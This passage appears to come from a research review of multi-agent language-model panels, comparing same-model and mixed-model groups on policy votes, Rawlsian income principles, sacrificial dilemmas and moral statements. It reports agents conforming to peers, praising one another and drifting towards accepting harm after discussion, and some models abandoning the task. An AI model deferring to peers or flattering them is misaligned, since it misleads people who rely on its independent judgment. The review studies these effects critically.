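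The Borda margin also counts second choices. An option gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up, divided by the maximum score of 2N. The number of "effective perspectives" is the Shannon entropy of the first choices, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is an option's share of the first-choice votes.

Suppose four of seven evaluators rank public housing first, rent control second and deregulation third. Two others prefer rent control, then public housing, then deregulation. The last one prefers deregulation, then public housing, then rent control.

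- The largest bloc has four votes, so FCC = (4 − 2.33) / (7 − 2.33) = 35.7%.
- Public housing gets 11 points, rent control 8 and deregulation 2, so the margin is (11 − 8) / 14 = 0.21.
- The first-choice shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so H = 1.38.

H is an entropy, not a number of perspectives as its name suggests. With base-2 logarithms, the effective number is 2^H, which is 2.6 options in the example.

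All three measures depend only on how the evaluators rank the options, so four evaluators who choose public housing for different reasons score the same as four who choose it for the same reason.

### A difference of about one vote

| Measure | Child welfare: A | B | C | Housing: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |
| Borda margin | 0.326 | 0.218 | 0.184 | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
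| Entropy of first choices | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 1.36 |

The average size of the largest bloc fell from 5.6 votes in A to 4.5 in B for child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 for housing. Both differences in FCC are significant (p < 0.001), with effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.50. These effect sizes mean that if one pairs every A run with every B run, the A run is more concentrated in 79% of the pairs for child welfare and 75% for housing, counting ties as half.

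Intensive support won all 25 child welfare runs in condition A and 32 of 35 in condition B. Mixing models added dissenting votes but rarely changed the outcome. It is unclear how artificial this consensus was, because the experiment had no human panels for comparison. Intensive support offers families more than the other options do, so people with quite different values might also agree on it.

In housing, the policy that won most often was different in mixed panels. Public housing won 23 of the 25 panels of copies, although on average fewer than five of the seven evaluators can have voted for it. The mixed panels chose rent control 15 times, public housing 12 times and deregulation three times, and tied five times. If a city consulted a mixed panel once, a second run might well give a different recommendation.

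The mixed housing panels spread their votes more evenly than chance would, so erratic voting by weak models does not explain their disagreement. They scored an FCC of 22.9%, while seven evaluators picking among three options at random would average about 29%. This happens when evaluators have stable, opposed preferences. Performance Focus and Risk Tolerance each chose deregulation in 74% of runs, the Security Focus evaluators chose rent control in 67%, and Pragmatism chose public housing in 91%.

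### Assigned values or the model's own leaning?

In condition B, the Pragmatism evaluator runs on Mistral-7B, the same model as every agent in condition A. It voted for public housing in 91% of housing runs and for intensive support in 94% of child welfare runs, the options that the all-Mistral panels almost always chose. The simpler explanation is that Mistral-7B tends to choose these options and that a perspective in the instructions only partly overrides this tendency, although pragmatism might itself favour both policies. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other discussions among agents. When the researchers put each issue directly to the underlying model, its answer generally matched the group's majority position in 65 to 76% of cases.

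Evaluators never see one another's rankings, so they can't form an echo chamber, and the difference between A and B is therefore mostly a composition effect. But the champions' models changed too, so the evaluators in B also heard different speeches. The experimenter thinks the debate causes much of the remaining agreement in child welfare, because rewriting the three options to sound equally attractive barely changed FCC, which was 48.6% afterward. But the models could simply prefer intensive support however it is described. A vote before the debate would separate the two explanations.

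A larger problem is that condition A tests only one of the seven models. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how much the choice of model can matter. They told five agents to answer 223 World Values Survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and measured the average distance between the agents' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this with 18 models, and single-model panels scored between 20.4 (Qwen2.5-32B) and 36.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The most common human answers in the five countries scored 44.1.

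Xu and colleagues then calculated the score for every possible assignment of the 18 models to the five agents, about 1.89 million assignments. The most varied mix scored only 1.65 points higher than the most varied single model. Mixing would appear to have an enormous benefit if that mix were compared with five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, but almost none if it were compared with five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results come from survey answers, not policy votes, but they make it risky to generalise from Mistral-7B to all same-model panels.

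The AI Council also ties each model to one perspective, so the experiment cannot show whether the votes would have come out differently if, for example, DeepSeek-R1-8B had played Pragmatism and Mistral-7B had played Performance Focus. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) handled this better in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, using a set of discussions about land use. They ran a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative on three small models, and rotated the models so that each one played every role. In a further condition, all three roles ran on Qwen3-8B.

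Bo and colleagues also measured how much the agents repeated themselves, which the AI Council experiment did not. Their non-repetition score falls when an agent's turn resembles its own previous turn. Without special instructions, the all-Qwen3 group scored 0.25 and the three mixed groups scored 0.39 to 0.46. The agents contradicted one another about equally often in both kinds of group. The comparison includes no all-Llama or all-Mistral group, so it can't rule out that Qwen3 simply repeats itself more than the other two models. The score also doesn't show whether one agent repeats another's argument, which matters more for a panel. Instructions mattered about as much as models. Telling the agents to list points of support, conflict and cooperation before answering raised the main mixed group's score from 0.43 to 0.62.

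### The coherence check

Some of the variety in condition B could come from evaluators that ignore their assigned values. To correct for this, the experimenter had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score how well each evaluator's reasoning was grounded in its assigned values. Condition C gives more weight to rankings whose reasoning scored higher. The scores are fairly stable. A second scoring of 70 assessments correlated with the first at 0.88, and GPT-5.2's scores for another sample correlated with Claude's at 0.74 in child welfare and 0.88 in housing.

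The check does not change the first-choice votes, so the new FCC values in condition C must come from weighted votes. In child welfare, weighting lowered FCC from 46.1% to 40.8% (p = 0.004). Two evaluators with poorly grounded reasoning, Pragmatism (average coherence 0.59) and Simplicity Preference (0.61), usually voted with the majority, so reducing their weight gave the dissenters more influence.

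In housing, FCC rose from 22.9% to 26.6%. The reported p-value of 0.96 comes from a one-tailed test for a decrease, so it doesn't show that there was no effect. A test for an increase on the same data would give about 0.04, so the increase may well be real.

According to the experimenter, weighting strengthened one coalition because the two most coherent evaluators, Performance Focus (0.95) and Risk Tolerance (0.86), both favoured deregulation, while the least coherent ones were spread over the other options. This explains who gained, but not quite why the votes became more concentrated. If the three Security Focus evaluators (0.72 on average) chose rent control, Performance Focus and Risk Tolerance chose deregulation, and the other two chose public housing, the weighted votes would be 2.16, 1.81 and 1.24, and the leader's share would fall slightly, from 43% to 41%. Extra weight for deregulation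 increases concentration only where deregulation already leads or overtakes the leader.

The runner-up may often have overtaken the leader, because weighting changed the Borda winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. Close contests may also be part of the reason, since the average lead in housing was only 1.4 points out of a possible 14. When two options are almost tied, nearly any change in the weights widens the gap between them, whereas a large lead can shrink as easily as grow.

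Vocabulary may also inflate an evaluator's coherence score, as the experimenter acknowledges, because some options suit the language of a particular perspective. An argument for faster building, for example, will naturally sound like Performance Focus.

Only the coherence scores in the experiment take the evaluators' reasons into account, and they measure whether a reason fits its assigned value, not whether it differs from the other reasons. The experimenter used them to roughly sort agreements between opposed perspectives, such as Security Focus and Risk Tolerance. In 34.3% of the pairs in each scenario, both sides reasoned coherently and disagreed. In child welfare, another 21.0% of pairs agreed even though at least one side's reasoning did not fit its values, compared with 7.6% in housing. This is the closest the study comes to measuring artificial consensus directly. However, three of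 the six pairs involve creativity, a perspective no evaluator had, so the experimenter could test those pairs only indirectly.

Before settling on this check, the experimenter tried to improve the evaluators' reasoning through further discussion, but each attempt failed. When evaluators read criticisms of the options, they tended to switch to an option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had supported before. Votes still flipped when each evaluator saw only the criticism from its natural opponent. When evaluators were asked to reread their own reasoning and check it against their values, none changed their votes in ten test runs. These small models seem to either keep a position or abandon it entirely, so letting them read one another's objections increased consensus without any sign that they had weighed the arguments.

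### Fair incomes behind a veil of ignorance

Deck and colleagues rebuilt an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who had tested an idea of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which rules people would choose for a society if a "veil of ignorance" hid their own place in it. In the original experiment, 34 groups of five students each had to agree on one of four principles for distributing income:

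- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible, but guarantee everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between rich and poor.

The students first ranked the principles individually and practised with real payoffs. They then talked for at least five minutes and voted by secret ballot. Their pay depended on the principle they chose and on a random draw that assigned each student to an income class. If they could not agree unanimously, chance decided the payoffs.

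NormCoRe is a method for recording what changes when AI agents replace the people in such an experiment. Some parts, such as the tables of incomes, carry over directly, but a program has to spell out things that people do without instructions. Each agent had a role description telling it to behave like a college student and a memory with a length limit. Discussions lasted at most ten rounds by default, with agents speaking one at a time in random order, and each agent privately assessed its strategy before speaking. Payoffs were numbers in an imaginary bank account. Deck and colleagues dropped the comprehension test, and the agents could not ask the experimenter questions or propose their own principle. The students had been free to propose one, though none did.

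The main condition used three Gemini 2.5 models. Another condition used three Chinese models (from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba), and another used three other American models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and two versions of Grok). The language conditions used the Gemini models again, with agents working in English, Mandarin or Spanish.

| Groups | Average with guaranteed minimum | Highest lowest income | Other principle | No agreement | Total |
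|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini, English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini, Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups reach the same favourite principle as people but are more uniform. The figures support greater uniformity only for Gemini, and not very strongly. The favourite principle was chosen by 88% of Gemini groups and 68% of student groups (p = 0.08, exact test). The share was 64% for the other American models and 45% for the Chinese models, so both sets were less uniform than the students.

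The Chinese models were almost evenly divided between guaranteeing a minimum and raising the lowest income as far as possible. This could mean that each model sometimes chose one principle and sometimes the other, or that different models consistently chose different ones. We can't tell which from the table because Deck and colleagues pool the results of the three models. They also don't state whether the five agents in a group shared a model. NormCoRe shows that the choice of models affects the verdict, but it does not compare same-model groups with mixed ones.

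Among copies of the same model, changing the language of the instructions had nearly as large an effect. Spanish-speaking agents started with more varied individual rankings, kept more of that variety through the discussion, and failed to agree in 15 of 34 groups, compared with four in English.

In the main condition, the agents' individual rankings also moved closer to the group's choice than the students' rankings did. Either persuasion or conformity could explain this, since the agents gave their final rankings after the group had decided.

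Deck and colleagues analysed the agents' choices and rankings but not what they said, so it remains unclear whether groups that chose the same principle defended it in the same way. A group that chose a guaranteed minimum to prevent poverty would look the same in the results as one that chose it to insure its own members. The code and prompts are public, so other researchers could rerun the groups and sort the arguments into themes.

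## Sacrificial dilemmas discussed by pairs and triads

The AI Council's evaluators ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings, so the experiment couldn't show how discussion would have changed their judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, which worked either alone or in discussion groups of two or three. After talking, the groups rated harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable than the same models did alone. Further tests suggest that pairs of different models don't shift in this way. These results all concern ratings, and the study has little evidence on whether the agents' range of arguments changed.

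### The dilemmas and the procedure

The question in a sacrificial dilemma is whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save a larger number. Utilitarian reasoning means judging an act by its consequences for everyone affected. Deontological reasoning means judging it by duties and prohibitions, which can hold even when breaking them would lead to a better result.

In one example from the study, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, has no legal way to prevent it, and considers poisoning the patient. A utilitarian argument for the poisoning is that one death would prevent many, while a deontological argument against it is that a doctor must not kill a patient, however many lives it would save.

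Poisoning the patient makes this a *personal* dilemma, because the doctor does the harm directly. In the *impersonal* version, the doctor presses a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life. The outcome is the same, but people tend to accept indirect harm more readily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), for example, participants considered a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Both younger and older participants were more likely to approve of flipping a switch to send the trolley towards one person than of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it.

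An agent working alone wrote a private argument and a rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 meaning neither. In the main group condition, two or three copies of a model talked for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each agent then wrote a reflection with a final rating, on the understanding that the others would not see it. This removes one reason to go along with the group, although the agent can still see the whole discussion.

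### A shift towards accepting harm

The steps between ratings may not be equal, so the researchers used ordinal regression, which relies only on the order of the ratings. It estimates how taking part in a group changes the odds of a rating at or above any given level, such as 5. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) An estimate of β means the odds are multiplied by e^β. The last column below applies each estimate to an invented dilemma that agents working alone rate 5 or higher 20% of the time.

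| Group compared with solo | Estimate | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 0.31 | 1.36 | 25% |
| Personal dilemmas | 0.64 | 1.89 | 32% |
| Impersonal dilemmas | −0.02 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Gemma3 | 1.65 | 5.21 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.42 | 46% |
| Llama3.3 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 1.99 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 31% |

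The estimates come from a conference poster by Keshmirian and colleagues. The single-model estimates appear to cover only personal dilemmas. The shift in personal dilemmas is clear (p < 0.001), while the shift in impersonal dilemmas is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for personal dilemmas was 0.74 in pairs and 0.55 in triads, so larger groups did not shift more overall. The exception was GPT-4.1, which shifted only in groups of three or four.

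The shift is modest in points on the rating scale. When the models worked alone, their average ratings on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. These two models are 2.13 apart on the regression scale, so one unit corresponds to roughly 0.4 points. The shift in personal dilemmas is therefore about a quarter of a point, and even Gemma3's is only about 0.7. On this rough conversion, no model's average would reach the midpoint of 4, so the groups mostly judged the harm less wrong rather than right.

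The gap between GPT-4.1 and QwQ is also larger than the shift discussion caused in any model. Knowing which model gave a rating can therefore be more useful for predicting it than knowing whether the model had discussed the case.

The models started on the "unacceptable" side, and in groups their average moved towards the middle of the scale. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, by contrast, discussion made opinions more extreme, as one would expect in an echo chamber. The agents here may have influenced one another strongly, but they did not simply reinforce their initial verdict.

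### Different routes to the same rating

An agent may approve of poisoning the patient because it gives great weight to the lives saved, gives little weight to the rule against killing, or simply favours action over inaction. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't separate these explanations, because all three lead to the same answer.

Keshmirian and colleagues therefore also used the CNI model, a method from moral psychology named after consequences, norms and inaction. Its dilemmas vary in whether acting leads to the better outcome and whether a moral norm supports acting. The table shows what an agent would do if only one of the three affected its answer.

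| Type of dilemma | Better outcome from | Norm supports | Only outcomes count | Only norms count | Always prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-congruent | acting | acting | acts | acts | does not act |
| Action-incongruent | acting | not acting | acts | does not act | does not act |
| Omission-congruent | not acting | not acting | does not act | does not act | does not act |
| Omission-incongruent | not acting | acting | does not act | acts | does not act |

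Poisoning the patient is action-incongruent. Comparing an agent's answers across all four types of dilemma shows which factor drives its judgments. The researchers also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that scores impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to cause harm for a greater good.

According to the poster, discussion affected the models differently. Groups of Gemma3 became more utilitarian only when the act broke no moral norm. Groups of GPT-4.1 gave more weight to outcomes and to everyone's welfare. Llama3.3 favoured the best overall result even when this broke a norm, and Qwen3 and QwQ became more willing to endorse acting when it brought the greatest benefit. Qwen2.5's judgments hardly changed outside personal dilemmas.

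These profiles are less certain than the shift. In an early preprint of the study, GPT-4.1 was mostly deontological but became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was high, and QwQ maximised benefit whether that required action or inaction. The poster describes both models differently. The preprint also reported that groups of Llama3.3 became more favourable even to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. A general tendency to judge more leniently after a discussion could explain that, but a utilitarian shift cannot.

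Human groups also accept sacrificial harm more readily than individuals do. Their shift seems to come mainly from greater sensitivity to consequences, while sensitivity to norms and reluctance to act stay about the same. Keshmirian and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's anxiety fell along with the shift, perhaps because sharing responsibility makes a harmful choice easier. It isn't clear what would correspond to this in a language model.

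The comparison is also limited because people in a discussion group differ from one another, whereas the agents in the main experiment were copies. If human groups shift despite their differences and mixed-model pairs do not, the shifts in human groups and in groups of identical agents probably have different causes, even if the ratings look similar.

### Copies, different models and different sizes

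The early preprint did not include tests of group composition. The poster gives three estimates, under the heading "Group vs. Solo Contrasts":

| Pair | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | +0.29 | 0.07 |
| Different models | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| Models of different sizes | +1.40 | 0.17 |

The first two estimates both involve only pairs, so group size can't explain the difference, though it might in NomicLaw. The result is therefore unusually relevant to whether model diversity changes the effect of discussion, at least for verdicts.

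If the heading is accurate, talking to a copy multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.34, while talking to a different model multiplied them by 0.74 (a log-odds estimate of −0.30). Mixed pairs would then be less willing to accept harm than agents working alone. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, instead describes the −0.30 as a weakening of the shift. That would make sense if the estimate compared mixed pairs with same-model pairs, because the two effects would then nearly cancel and mixed pairs would accept harm about as readily as solo agents. On either reading, mixed pairs accepted harm less readily than pairs of copies did.

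Compromise alone would not produce either estimate. If one agent starts at 2 and the other at 4, and they agree on 3, their average hasn't changed. Something else must have moved the same-model pairs up and kept the mixed pairs from doing the same.

One possibility is an uneven choice of models. The poster does not list which models the researchers paired. GPT-4.1 and QwQ differ by 2.13 when they work alone, seven times the size of the mixed-pair estimate, so a few extra pairs with GPT-4.1 could lower the average before any discussion. GPT-4.1 also showed no shift in pairs, so pairs that include it would be a poor test of whether mixing models removes the shift. The selection of models probably differed from the main experiment, because same-model pairs shifted by only 0.29 here, compared with 0.74 for pairs in personal dilemmas.

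The estimate for models of different sizes is harder to interpret. Since +0.29 means a shift towards accepting harm, +1.40 in the same column should mean a much stronger shift in the same direction, multiplying the odds by about four. But Papernotes describes it as a reversal towards deontological judgments. The poster is the better source, and its positive sign favours a shift towards accepting harm. Still, the signs in this study are not always reliable. In the early preprint, a table comparing groups with solo models showed negative estimates for impartial concern in five of the six models, while the text reported a significant increase. The printed test statistic for the size comparison, 9.28, also doesn't match the other numbers, since 1.40 divided by 0.17 is about 8.2.

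The direction of this result is therefore unsettled, which matters for anyone designing a group of agents. If the sign in the poster is correct, pairing a large model with a small one amplifies the shift far more than pairing copies does, so mixing models is not a general remedy. If the sign in Papernotes is correct, the same pairing is by far the most effective remedy in the study.

The reported p-values are probably somewhat too small. The published regression formula accounts for differences between dilemmas and between repeated presentations of a dilemma, but not for the influence that agents in one discussion have on each other. In the worst case, where two partners' ratings always move together, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Even after correcting for this, the p-values for same-model and mixed-model pairs would be below 0.01. The formula also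 treats the effect of discussion as the same for every dilemma, so the estimates are less informative about how groups would respond to new ones.

### Pairs told to reason in opposite ways

In another test, Keshmirian and colleagues instructed agents to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral style. Pairs of deontologists moved towards utilitarian ratings by 0.377 between the first round and the joint result (p = 0.010), while pairs of agents with different styles moved away from them by 0.323 (p < 0.0001). The researchers consider mixing styles a promising way to undo the utilitarian shift because it only requires changing the instructions.

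The first round is an imperfect baseline because the second speaker has already read the first speaker's argument. Of the two results, the one for two deontologists is weaker. If its p-value was calculated by treating partners as independent, the worst-case correction would raise it from 0.01 to about 0.07.

Both movements could come from agents drifting away from their instructions. Fadel and colleagues found that assigned opinions lost much of their variety even when agents wrote alone. Suppose a model would normally rate an act 3, and instructions make a deontologist start at 2 and a utilitarian at 6. Both kinds of pair would then drift towards 3, two deontologists up from an average of 2 and an opposed pair down from an average of 4. This matches the pattern in the experiment without either agent persuading the other.

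The poster gives no result for pairs of two utilitarians, which would help to test this explanation. If their ratings fell, the agents would probably be returning to their usual judgments, whereas a further rise would look more like a real effect of discussion.

### Is it the discussion or just more thinking?

The shift might come from six rounds of further reflection rather than from having a partner. To test this, Keshmirian and colleagues ran a self-debate in which one model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning.

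The poster describes this control but doesn't report its outcome. Papernotes reports that self-debate produced no significant shift, but gives no estimate. If that is correct, longer reflection does not explain the result. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, however, writing alone produced most of the change.

Even a clear null result would leave some doubt, because self-debate changes the instructions as well as the number of agents. A single agent is prompted to criticize its own argument, which may make it more cautious, while a group is prompted to reach consensus, which may make its members more lenient.

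Small changes in wording can greatly change how models answer sacrificial dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined a finding that o1-mini, a reasoning model, was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o. It reworded the trolley prompt to remove problems with framing and memorised examples, and GPT-4o then gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. Keshmirian's solo and group prompts also differ in wording, as well as in whether the models discuss the dilemma. Wording is less likely to affect the comparison between same-model and mixed-model pairs, provided both kinds of pair received the same prompt.

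### Ratings rise while arguments repeat

A group's average rating can rise without its views narrowing. If three agents move from ratings of 1, 3 and 5 to 2, 4 and 6, they still disagree as much as before.

The researchers published one complete discussion, which shows that ratings and arguments can follow different patterns. In the scenario, an enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, and will take both if the parent refuses to choose one. Two agents discussed whether choosing is morally acceptable. Over twelve turns, their ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Afterward, one agent privately gave a 7 and the other a 6.

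Most of the arguments came early. The first turn included complicity in the enemy's crime, the chance to save one child, the parent's lack of freedom and the violation of human rights. The second added long-term psychological harm. In the fourth turn, one agent called the choice an act of "moral resilience", and this phrase appeared in every turn that followed. The only notable later addition was the idea that people can grow after trauma, first as individuals and then collectively. Otherwise the agents mostly praised and restated what they had written while their ratings rose.

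In the first turn, the violation of human rights was a reason for a low rating. In the last few turns, it appeared only as a concession before the agents explained why the choice deserved understanding. A count of themes would miss this important change in role, because a coder would record the theme of rights at both the start and the end of the discussion.

The discussion also shows that "utilitarian" is a loose label for a high rating. The agents mentioned saving one child, but they relied increasingly on duress, empathy and resilience, which excuse the parent without comparing the number of lives. The researchers chose this one discussion as an illustration, so it can't show how common the pattern is. A broader check also suggests that the label is loose. People rated about 1% of the agents' arguments for how strongly they supported a utilitarian approach. Their scores correlated with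 the agents' own ratings at 0.58, so the agents' ratings account for only about a third of the variation in how utilitarian the arguments seemed to readers.

Automated analyses of the texts did not explain the shift either. Arguments that focused more on harm came with lower ratings, but the correlations were weak (−0.16 to −0.19), accounting for less than 4% of the variation. Whether the language was abstract or concrete made almost no difference. The researchers expected agents to use more phrases that signal openness to another view, such as hedges, in discussion than in solo answers, but most of these were less common in discussion.

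The emotional tone did change. A program that classifies text by emotion labelled 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as disgusted. Neutral arguments rose from 37% to 51%, and fearful ones from 20% to 24%. A second program found approval in 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments. Groups may have approved more of the harmful acts, but some of the extra approval may be for the partner, since nearly every reply in the published discussion praises the other agent's contribution.

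## Six-agent panels rating moral statements

Unlike Keshmirian and colleagues' study, *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) used the same prompt for solo agents and groups. Every agent was told that it belonged to a group, even when it was answering alone. All the panels had six members, either six copies of one model or six different models, which makes the comparison fairer than NomicLaw's five against ten. Mixing models didn't make agents less likely to cite one another's opinions as a reason.

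### Ninety statements and four rounds

The agents rated 90 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Forty concern instrumental harm (harm done for a greater good). One example is that it is acceptable to inflict extreme pain in an experiment certain to yield a painkiller for millions. The other 50 concern impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone). One example is that people have a duty to share food equally with a stranger in a survival situation.

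Nearly all of the statements come from *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, in which Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues expanded the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale tenfold. Keshmirian and colleagues also used that scale. Most of the 15 models that Marraffini and colleagues tested favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, so six different models may agree on a good deal before they talk.

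Erisken and colleagues used inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, all of them old by late 2026. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and each could read everything that came before. On every turn, an agent wrote one sentence of reasoning and gave a rating. The researchers ran each statement 12 times, with a fresh panel each time, for a total of 1,080 discussions for each of the six same-model panels and 1,080 for the mixed one.

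The first speaker in a panel has read nothing from the other agents, so it should answer like an agent working alone. Its ratings did match the solo ratings for all six models, so any later difference must arise during the discussion. That difference could come from answering repeatedly rather than from reading the other agents. The comparison can't rule this out, because no solo agent answered the same statement four times in a row.

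Most panels of either kind ended with all six agents giving the same rating. Erisken and colleagues had chosen a prompt that would produce this result, so it is weak evidence of how readily agents agree.

### The same statement in reverse

The researchers also reversed each statement and the scale together, so that a given rating kept its meaning. In the reversed version of the painkiller statement, it is morally correct to let millions go on suffering rather than cause extreme pain in an experiment, and 7 stands for "strongly disagree". An agent that favours the experiment should give a high number to both versions.

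Most models answered inconsistently. Their ratings for instrumental harm changed a lot, sometimes crossing the neutral point, while their ratings for beneficence changed less and in both directions. Llama's ratings, by contrast, were stable for harm but changed a lot for beneficence. Erisken and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers makes models react mainly to the first harm a sentence mentions.

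A simpler explanation is that many of the reversed statements aren't true opposites. Someone may think that neither the painful experiment nor the continued suffering is "a morally correct action". That person would disagree with both statements, scoring perhaps 2 on the original and 6 on the reversal, without contradiction. Likewise, sharing food equally and keeping most of it might both be permissible but not required.

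Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how much harm the agents would accept. The panels were also sensitive to wording, and a mixed panel offers little protection against this if most of its members react in the same way.

### Ratings at the ends of the scale

After discussion, ratings gathered more at the two ends of the scale. Among panels of identical agents, this was clearest for DeepSeek and Llama, and it also happened in the mixed panels. Fadel and colleagues similarly found more extreme opinions, whereas responses to Keshmirian's sacrificial dilemmas moved towards the midpoint.

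The evidence for this spread is mostly visual. Erisken and colleagues compared ratings with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. The test doesn't detect ratings spreading equally towards 1 and 7. This may be why it found no significant difference for DeepSeek (p = 0.89) or Llama (p = 0.76) on the original wording, even though both showed the clearest spread.

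The researchers also conclude that one cannot predict a panel's ratings from those of single agents. They report significant differences in eight of twelve comparisons between solo agents and panels of copies, but only six of the printed p-values are clearly below 0.05, and a seventh is right at it. Most of the differences are also tiny. The two largest are for Llama on the reversed statements, where only 42% of the final ratings were usable, and Gemini on the original ones, where 64% were. Gemini often returned nothing, and Llama often replied that the group had already agreed and need not go on. The missing ratings could account for some of the difference.

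The largest effect for the mixed panels, 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no difference, is for instrumental harm in the original wording, but it probably results from a mistake. Solo agents gave 6,239 usable ratings of original statements and 6,332 of reversed ones, and the comparison for the original wording uses 12,571 solo ratings, exactly the sum. It therefore seems to compare the panels' ratings of one wording with solo ratings of both, and wording alone changed the harm ratings a great deal. For the reversed statements, where the comparison uses the correct counts, the effects are 0.00 for harm and 0.11 for beneficence. Mixed panels may be fairly predictable after all, at least on average.

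Llama gave a usable final rating of the original statements only 38% of the time in panels of its own copies, but at least 68% of the time in mixed panels. In the mixed panels, 6,139 of 6,480 final ratings were usable, and the 68% figure assumes that all the missing ones were Llama's. Llama seems to have stayed on the subject more often when other models were still discussing it.

### Citing the other agents

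Erisken and colleagues had another model, which they do not name, judge the one-sentence rationales. It gave each response between one and three of 26 labels. Ten labels are kinds of moral reasoning, such as duty, fairness, care or the greatest overall good. Eight describe how the agent dealt with the other agents, for example by building on their reasoning or holding out against them. The last eight cover the style and quality of the reasoning, including whether it was vague or circular.

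Giving each response several labels improves on NomicLaw's single dominant theme. But the researchers checked only that the judge's labels were consistent and properly formatted, not whether people would have chosen the same ones. They also did not count how many of the ten moral labels each kind of panel used, which would have been the most direct test of whether copies of one model offer a narrower range of arguments.

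They concentrated instead on a label called "peer pressure convergence", for agents that explicitly give the others as their reason for changing position. The judge's instructions list "based on the majority view" as a typical phrase, which suggests conformity, but also "others make a good point", which may mean that an argument persuaded the agent, so the label is best read as a count of appeals to peers.

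| Panel | Relevant responses that appeal to peers |
|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 62.8% |
| Six Llama agents | 42.7% |
| Six GPT agents | 24.8% |
| Six Qwen agents | 10.1% |
| Six DeepSeek agents | 4.3% |
| Six Gemini agents | 0.2% |
| Average of the six same-model panels | 24.2% |
| Mixed panel | 30.7% |

If each model had appealed to its peers as often in mixed groups as in groups of its own copies, the rate in mixed groups would have been about 24%. It was 6.5 points higher, so mixing models did not reduce deference here. But it may not have made agents more deferential either, because different models probably disagree more at the start, which gives them more chances to change position. They could even have deferred less often per disagreement. Erisken and colleagues don't report how often the agents disagreed in the first round.

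How often agents appeal to their peers depends far more on which models are on the panel than on whether the panel is mixed. At the rates in the table, agents would appeal to peers in about 5% of responses on a panel drawn from Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, and in about 43% on one drawn from Claude, Llama and GPT.

An agent that rarely appeals to its peers may still follow them, because it can give a different reason for its answer. In MAEBE, Qwen appealed to its peers in only a tenth of its responses. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested seven models on 78 moral dilemmas, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the same size and generation as the Qwen in MAEBE. Each agent first gave its own judgment, then read arguments from three copies of itself instructed to defend particular positions. When all three copies opposed Qwen, the probability it gave to its original answer fell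 by 0.39, the largest drop of the seven models.

### What "others agree" is worth

"The others agree" is at most evidence that there are good reasons to consider sharing food a duty. It doesn't explain what those reasons are, and its strength as evidence depends on whether the others reached their view independently.

Suppose that each judge is right 60% of the time on a question with two equally likely answers. If five independent judges agree, the probability that they are right is 88% (odds of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1). If the five are copies that always give the same answer, the probability stays at 60%. An agent that defers to five copies of itself therefore gains little evidence beyond its own first opinion, unless one of them raises an argument it had missed.

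Different models fall somewhere in between. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports how similar different judges' errors were in a task about headlines, using a statistic that is 0 for unrelated errors and approaches 1 as they coincide. The average was 0.387 for people and 0.855 for models. Speaking in turn weakens the evidence further. If the third agent follows the first two and the fourth cites all three, the fourth has counted the first two opinions twice.

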